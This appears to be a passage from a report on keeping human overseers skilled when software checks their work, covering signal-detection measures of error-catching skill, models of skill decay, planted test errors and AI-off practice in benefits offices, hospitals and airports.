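With 90 people in each group, the trial could probably detect a difference of about eight percentage points between the two groups' gains from extra time. Researchers would again need to count false alarms.

To confirm automation bias, researchers would check how caseworkers did on the test without the software. If caseworkers avoided mistakes there that they accepted from the software, they would have the skill but fail to use it. If fatigue were the cause, caseworkers would miss more errors late in a session than early on, so researchers should place the planted errors at random points.

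Authority should be tested separately. In a randomly chosen half of the sessions, each override could require a written justification and count against the caseworker's daily target, as it might in a real office. After every claim, caseworkers would tell the researchers in confidence whether they thought the recommendation was wrong. If they reported the same doubts under both rules but overrode fewer recommendations under the stricter one, the agency would have to change its targets, since its caseworkers would already be noticing the errors.

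## How much skill must be kept, and what keeping it costs

Lost skill may explain only some of the errors that overseers miss today, but it becomes critical when software fails and people have to do the task themselves. An employer therefore needs to know how much skill its staff must have when that happens, and what it costs to maintain it. The most detailed model of how much skill to keep comes from Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

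They consider an organisation in which people look for errors with the help of an automated checker. In a benefits office, this might be a program that flags possible faults in the decision software's recommendations for the caseworkers. If the checker breaks down, or the rules change and it no longer covers some of the claims, the caseworkers have to find the faults themselves.

### Measuring skill with hits and false alarms

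The *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the share of errors caught, or hit rate, with the false-alarm rate.

Suppose each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the caseworker. Faulty recommendations tend to look more suspicious than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. On a graph, their levels of suspicion form two bell curves of the same width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the caseworker is guessing. The caseworker rejects every recommendation that looks more suspicious than some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms, whereas greater skill or better evidence moves the curves apart.

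Suppose the office accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a bell curve, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the peak, so the threshold has to be 1.645 above the peak for sound recommendations. If the peak for faulty ones is at the same point, half of them lie above the threshold. A caseworker with a d′ of 1.645 therefore catches 50% of errors. To catch 90%, the faulty peak must be another 1.28 standard deviations higher, which gives a d′ of 2.926. The general formula is

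d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.645.

Gan and Gan measure skill by the square of d′, because the squares add up when evidence comes from independent sources. Catching 50% of errors requires a score of 2.71, and catching 90% requires 8.56. In their example, people with no training in the task score 0.25, enough to catch about 13% of errors. Training and practice must supply the rest, which is 2.46 for the 50% target and 8.31, or about 3.4 times as much, for the 90% target.

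### Why a better checker leaves less skill

The model divides time into periods, which could be months or quarters. Staff lose 15% of their trained skill each period. The organisation decides how much to replace through training and by having staff do some routine work by hand, so as to minimise the total cost of practice, training and missed errors. The table shows the results for three checkers after a long time without a failure, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

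| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Trained skill | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | None | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker catches the most errors while the checker works and the fewest when it fails. This is because skill adds so little while the checker works that paying for practice looks wasteful. Under the model's formula, an organisation with the best checker would catch 99.1% of errors with untrained staff and 99.9% with staff who have a skill of 5.12. With the weakest checker, the same skill raises detection from 47% to 87%, so paying for practice makes obvious sense.

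The calculation assumes that this organisation knows skill fades and bears all the harm from the errors it misses. Over many periods it misses fewer errors in total, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. But while the checker is down, it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other organisation, and a manager who looked only at the yearly total would not see this.

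Bainbridge warned that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. The model shows why even a well-run organisation might not make that investment.

### The price of a minimum detection rate

An organisation could require its staff to be able to catch at least 50% of errors without the checker at any time, instead of minimising its total costs. With the two weaker checkers, this adds no cost because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the best checker, it raises the total cost by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units, which is still well below the 1.203 with the middle checker. On these figures, the organisation should buy the best checker and pay for the practice as well.

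An organisation that bears only part of the harm has less reason to maintain its staff's skill. If it bears 30% and has the middle checker, it keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and its staff catch 23% of errors when the checker fails. This may be true of a benefits agency, since claimants suffer most from a wrong refusal. It supports setting the minimum skill level by law, or making agencies pay more for their mistakes.

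With a minimum, the organisation also doesn't have to estimate how often the checker will fail, which its records may not show. In the illustration, the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, and each failure lasts about eight periods on average. Most commercial software is probably much more dependable. If failures were rarer, an organisation that minimised its costs would have even less reason to keep skill, and the minimum would presumably add more than 15%.

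During a failure, an organisation can also catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. Staff with the skill left by the best checker catch 21.5% of errors if they reject 5% of sound outputs, and 50.6% if they reject 20%. With the middle checker, the same change raises the share of errors caught from 50.0% to 78.9%. The skill needed to catch 90% of errors falls by almost half, from 8.31 to 4.26.

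Suppose an office handles 1,000 recommendations during the failure and 20 of them are faulty. Caseworkers with the middle level of skill would catch about 16 faults instead of 10, but would wrongly reject 196 sound recommendations instead of 49. That may be acceptable for a week if rejection only means that a colleague reviews the recommendation, but it would be much worse if claimants had to wait for their money. In the extreme case, the office suspends all decisions until somebody repairs the checker.

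### The reserve needed until training helps

An organisation might plan to keep little skill and retrain its staff when the checker fails. In the table, the differences nearly disappear after ten periods because retraining starts at once and helps from the next period, but real training often takes longer.

Gan and Gan give a simple example. Staff need a skill of 1, they lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that begins on the day of the failure first helps four periods later. Staff who start with exactly 1 have 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To still have 1 after three periods, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.729, or 1.372. In general:

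starting skill = skill needed ÷ (share that survives each period)^(periods until training helps − 1)

When skill is converted back into the percentage of errors caught, staff who must never fall below 50% have to start at about 60%, and those who must never fall below 90% at about 96%. If training took eight periods instead of four, staff would have to start with more than twice the required skill.

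The rule overstates the need if newly trained staff are already due to arrive or the failure ends sooner. It also assumes that people regain no skill from doing the work by hand during the failure, which seems pessimistic for experienced staff who are rusty but more realistic for people who never learned the task. A hospital can't train a radiologist during a software failure, so it would need to have enough skilled radiologists beforehand, borrow some or send patients elsewhere.

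How long failures last matters as well as how often they happen. If a supplier promises that a checker will work 99% of the time, it could still be down for a quarter of an hour each day or for three and a half days once a year. Staff can often postpone decisions for a quarter of an hour, but over three days they may have to make hundreds without help.

### What the model leaves out

All these percentages come from values that Gan and Gan chose to illustrate the model, not from measurements of any real office or hospital. Only the direction of the results could apply to real workplaces, and even that depends on several assumptions.

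The first is that skill and the checker are substitutes, so a better checker makes extra skill less useful while the checker is working. In the model, this always holds if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. But some tools make skill more valuable. A program that shows a caseworker two conflicting documents is most useful to someone who knows which one the rules favour, so an office with such a tool would have more reason to keep its experts.

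The organisation must also notice that the checker has failed, and the model applies only from that day. If a rule changes and the checker keeps applying the old one without warning, caseworkers may trust it for months.

One change in the rules could both disable the checker and cause a wave of wrong recommendations, and fraudsters might submit false claims when they learn that the checker is down. The model also leaves out these cases, because it assumes that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker works. In either case, an organisation that had planned for average conditions would have too little skill. A minimum detection rate is a more reliable standard, because it applies to each error however many there are.

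Finally, people in the model make full use of whatever the checker tells them. The model leaves out automation bias, fatigue and time pressure, so a real organisation could keep enough skill and still miss many errors.

### How much practice other models call for

Gan and Gan's main result depends on people adding something while the checker works. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) focus on workers who are worse at the task than a functioning AI. Involving them lowers output, and the firm benefits from their skill only when the AI fails. If these workers can't move to another employer, the firm involves them less when the AI is more reliable, because the firm will rarely need them.

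Yet the more reliable the AI is, the more involvement it takes to maintain their skill. In this model, workers lose skill when they leave the work to the AI, and build it when they are involved and the AI sometimes fails. The share of work that must involve them to keep their skill constant is

rate of loss ÷ (rate of learning × share of failures + rate of loss)

Singh and colleagues use example rates of 0.3 for loss and 0.5 for learning. At those rates, the share is 86% if the AI fails 10% of the time and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. *The Institutional Window* (2026) applies the same formula to particular occupations and concludes that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the AI to maintain their unaided skill.

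A hospital that followed this advice would lose most of the benefit of its software. The figure is so high because the formula counts only failures as opportunities to learn. *The Institutional Window* also considers that people might build skill by actively checking correct outputs. If they learned as much from these as from failures, the share in the example above would drop to 37.5%, however reliable the AI was. The amount of unaided work an employer has to pay for therefore depends heavily on whether reviewing builds skill, which the experiment with caseworkers proposed earlier would help to settle.

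Singh and colleagues also find that competition for staff can change who gets practice. A firm that wants only a fallback involves its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and cost less. If workers can leave for jobs that teach them more, firms may instead involve the most skilled workers still below the AI's level, which could leave junior staff with the least practice even though they need it most.

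A working paper from Dartmouth College models workers who decide whether to check an AI's output but don't bear the full cost of errors. Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor, who developed the model with James Siderius, explain it in Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. In the model, the danger is greatest when the AI is generally reliable but inconsistent, because workers check an obviously bad AI and an excellent one does little harm unchecked. Improving the AI can then reduce the firm's profits, since workers become more tempted to pass on its answers unchecked and the firm has to pay them more to stay vigilant. Making lost skill easier to regain can also backfire, because people assume they can catch up later.

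This seems to contradict Gan and Gan, who describe an organisation that is worst prepared when it has the best checker. But the Dartmouth researchers are concerned with everyday errors that nobody checks for, while Gan and Gan are concerned with what happens when the checker suddenly stops working. A hospital whose software improved from erratic to excellent would escape the danger of unchecked everyday errors but be more exposed if the software suddenly failed.

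Three other models suggest that waiting for a problem to appear is risky. In one, from *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), a manager who fully foresees the loss of skill may still adopt AI that eventually leaves workers less productive than before, because the gains come first. Managers who care mainly about the near future accept larger losses. Caosun and Aral assume that someone who uses AI for half of their work ends up with half of their potential skill, a much larger loss than the colonoscopy studies found, though those studies were short.

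The other two concern how people become dependent on AI. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, assume that people delegate more whenever AI seems to outperform them. Two people who start with nearly the same skill can then end up with very different levels of skill, and a more capable AI can increase the risk of ending up with little. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who copy their more successful peers. A temporary advantage to using AI, such as low prices, can leave them dependent on it even after the advantage has gone.

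All these models assume that skill fades when people rely on AI, so they can't be evidence that it does. But they do give an employer a reason to measure its staff's unaided skill before introducing an AI system, while it can still easily change its mind.

### How large a test must be

To measure unaided skill, an employer gives overseers new cases with known answers and switches the checker off. Suppose a caseworker reviews 100 faulty and 100 sound recommendations, catches 50 of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects five of the sound ones. Their measured d′ is 1.645. According to Gan and Gan, the standard error is about 0.25, so about two-thirds of such tests would give a result within 0.25 of the person's true d′.

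The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 1.16 to 2.13, which corresponds to catching between 31% and 69% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test shows clearly that the caseworker could not catch 90%, but it would probably not detect a small decline from one year to the next. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16. Adding sound cases helps this much because the caseworker rejects so few of them that one or two more rejections change the score a lot.

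In the illustration, staff with the middle checker would lose 0.37 units of trained skill in one period without practice or training. One person's test score has a standard error of about 0.8 units. By a rough calculation, an office would need to test about 75 people before and after such a period to have an 80% chance of detecting the average loss. A small office could combine its results with other offices' results or wait longer between tests. Testing also takes a lot of time, since 200 cases at three minutes each take ten hours.

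An employer can learn more by testing staff both with and without the checker, and by testing the checker alone on the same cases. If people and checker contribute independent evidence and people use all of it, the squares of their separate d′ scores should add up to the square of their joint score. This works only if the checker reports how suspicious each case is, because a simple pass or fail discards some of its evidence. With the middle checker, the squares are 2.71 for the staff and 6.25 for the checker, a total of 8.96. If the square of the joint score were only 7, the staff might be deferring to the checker when they should not, or both might be missing the same errors. More practice might not fix either problem. A fall in the checker's own score on recent cases could also reveal a silent failure.

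Regular tests reveal lost skills that would otherwise go unnoticed. At the accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila described, having staff solve a few depreciation problems each year without the software could have exposed the lost knowledge before a client did.

### Planting errors in daily work

Real errors may be too rare or too hard to identify for a test, so employers can plant errors instead, either in a separate test or during ordinary work. Many airports already do this by showing baggage screeners fake threats.

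Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate on the fake threats must take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the fake threats. But the system scores only the hit rate. At a hit rate of 88%, screeners who stop 5% of harmless bags would have a d′ of about 2.8, while those who stop 20% would have a d′ of about 2.0.

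The fakes also have to be convincing. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and 34% appeared to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. Screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the threats, and their scores would then overstate their skill. An office that reviews AI recommendations should likewise plant errors that resemble the AI's mistakes.

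Planted errors can also change how people behave, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that miss rates in earlier experiments rose from about 10% to 30% or 40%, mainly because people raised their threshold for reporting a target, while their d′ changed little. A caseworker with a d′ of 2.5 who rejects 5% of sound recommendations catches 80% of errors. If errors are so rare that the same caseworker becomes reluctant to object and rejects only 0.5% of sound recommendations, they catch 47% of errors, although their skill is the same.

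A test in which half the cases are faulty can therefore measure skill fairly but overstate the share of errors the person catches in daily work. To measure that share, the office needs to plant occasional errors in the daily work. It must also record how often the person rejects sound cases, so that it can tell whether their skill or their readiness to reject a case has changed.

Planted errors seem better suited to measuring oversight than to improving it, since they have a mixed record of helping people catch more errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting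 test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But an employer should not react to one or two misses, because someone who catches 80% of errors will miss at least two of five planted errors about a quarter of the time. If staff miss a planted error, the office also has to remove it before it reaches a claimant.

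### Working with the AI off

Seeded errors can reveal that skill is fading, but people need practice to keep it. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend regular AI-off sessions for trainees, along with competence assessments and teaching about the polyps that software tends to miss. Their article is a companion to the letter in which van de Sande and colleagues proposed AI-off periods for hospitals. They note that professional societies are already writing guidelines for training with AI, but based on scarce evidence. No trials seem to compare experienced staff who have AI-off sessions with similar staff who don't. The best support for these sessions is indirect, such as the finding that airline pilots who had flown more recently flew more accurately by hand.

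Some employers require a smaller amount of unaided work. Singh and colleagues report that the oil company Shell has its early-career employees frame a problem themselves before using AI. Other institutions make people handle a minimum number of cases before they can use AI. These rules make newcomers practise at the start, but a minimum before access does nothing to maintain the skill afterwards.

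The extra staff time depends on how much slower the unaided work is. Suppose a caseworker takes 10 minutes to review a recommendation and 30 minutes to decide a claim by hand. If caseworkers decide one claim in ten by hand, the average rises to 12 minutes, an increase of 20%. At 31%, the share of routine work that Gan and Gan's organisation keeps for practice with the middle checker, the increase is 62%. At the 90% that *The Institutional Window* suggests for radiologists, it is 180%, nearly as much as deciding every claim by hand. The models differ too much for an office to choose a figure from them. It could randomly assign some caseworkers to decide one claim in ten by hand and others one in three, then compare their scores after a year.

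If caseworkers can choose which claims to decide by hand, they may pick the easy ones and keep only the skill those require. Managers would avoid this by selecting claims at random, and they could still exclude urgent ones.

Rotating staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task spreads the unaided work among them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, partly to prevent fatigue. The Japanese colonoscopy centre with AI in half of its examination rooms came close to this arrangement, and unaided detection held up there. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who always used AI, so it can't show that working in the rooms without AI preserved the skill. Rotation between different jobs is less likely to help, because a caseworker who spends a month answering telephones gets a rest from the software but doesn't practise deciding claims.

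### Simulation instead of live work

People can also practise on simulated cases, as reactor operators do for emergencies they may never face. Gan and Gan cite a review by McGaghie and colleagues (2011), which found that medical training using simulation and deliberate practice produced better results for specific skills than traditional clinical training. This is encouraging, but the review concerns learning particular skills, and an overseer may have to maintain a broad skill for decades.

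For much office and diagnostic work, simulation needs no special equipment. People could also practise on the stored scans and settled claims suggested earlier for yearly tests. They would find out immediately whether they were right, which often doesn't happen in live work. The employer could include many more rare and difficult cases than a person would meet in a year of live work. No patient or claimant would have to wait longer or go without the benefit of the software.

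Stored cases may still leave out things that matter. An old claim comes with a complete file, so it gives no practice in noticing during an interview that the claimant has left something out. Old cases also reflect the rules and kinds of error of their time, and Bainbridge's point that nobody can simulate an unknown fault applies to them too. When a checker fails because the work has changed, people face cases unlike those they practised on.

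Gan and Gan warn that equal hours of training don't guarantee equal learning. An office could have some caseworkers spend a day a month on stored claims and others spend the same time deciding live claims by hand, then test both groups on new cases with the software off. If the stored-claims group did as well, including on claims under recently changed rules, the office could drop the slower live practice.
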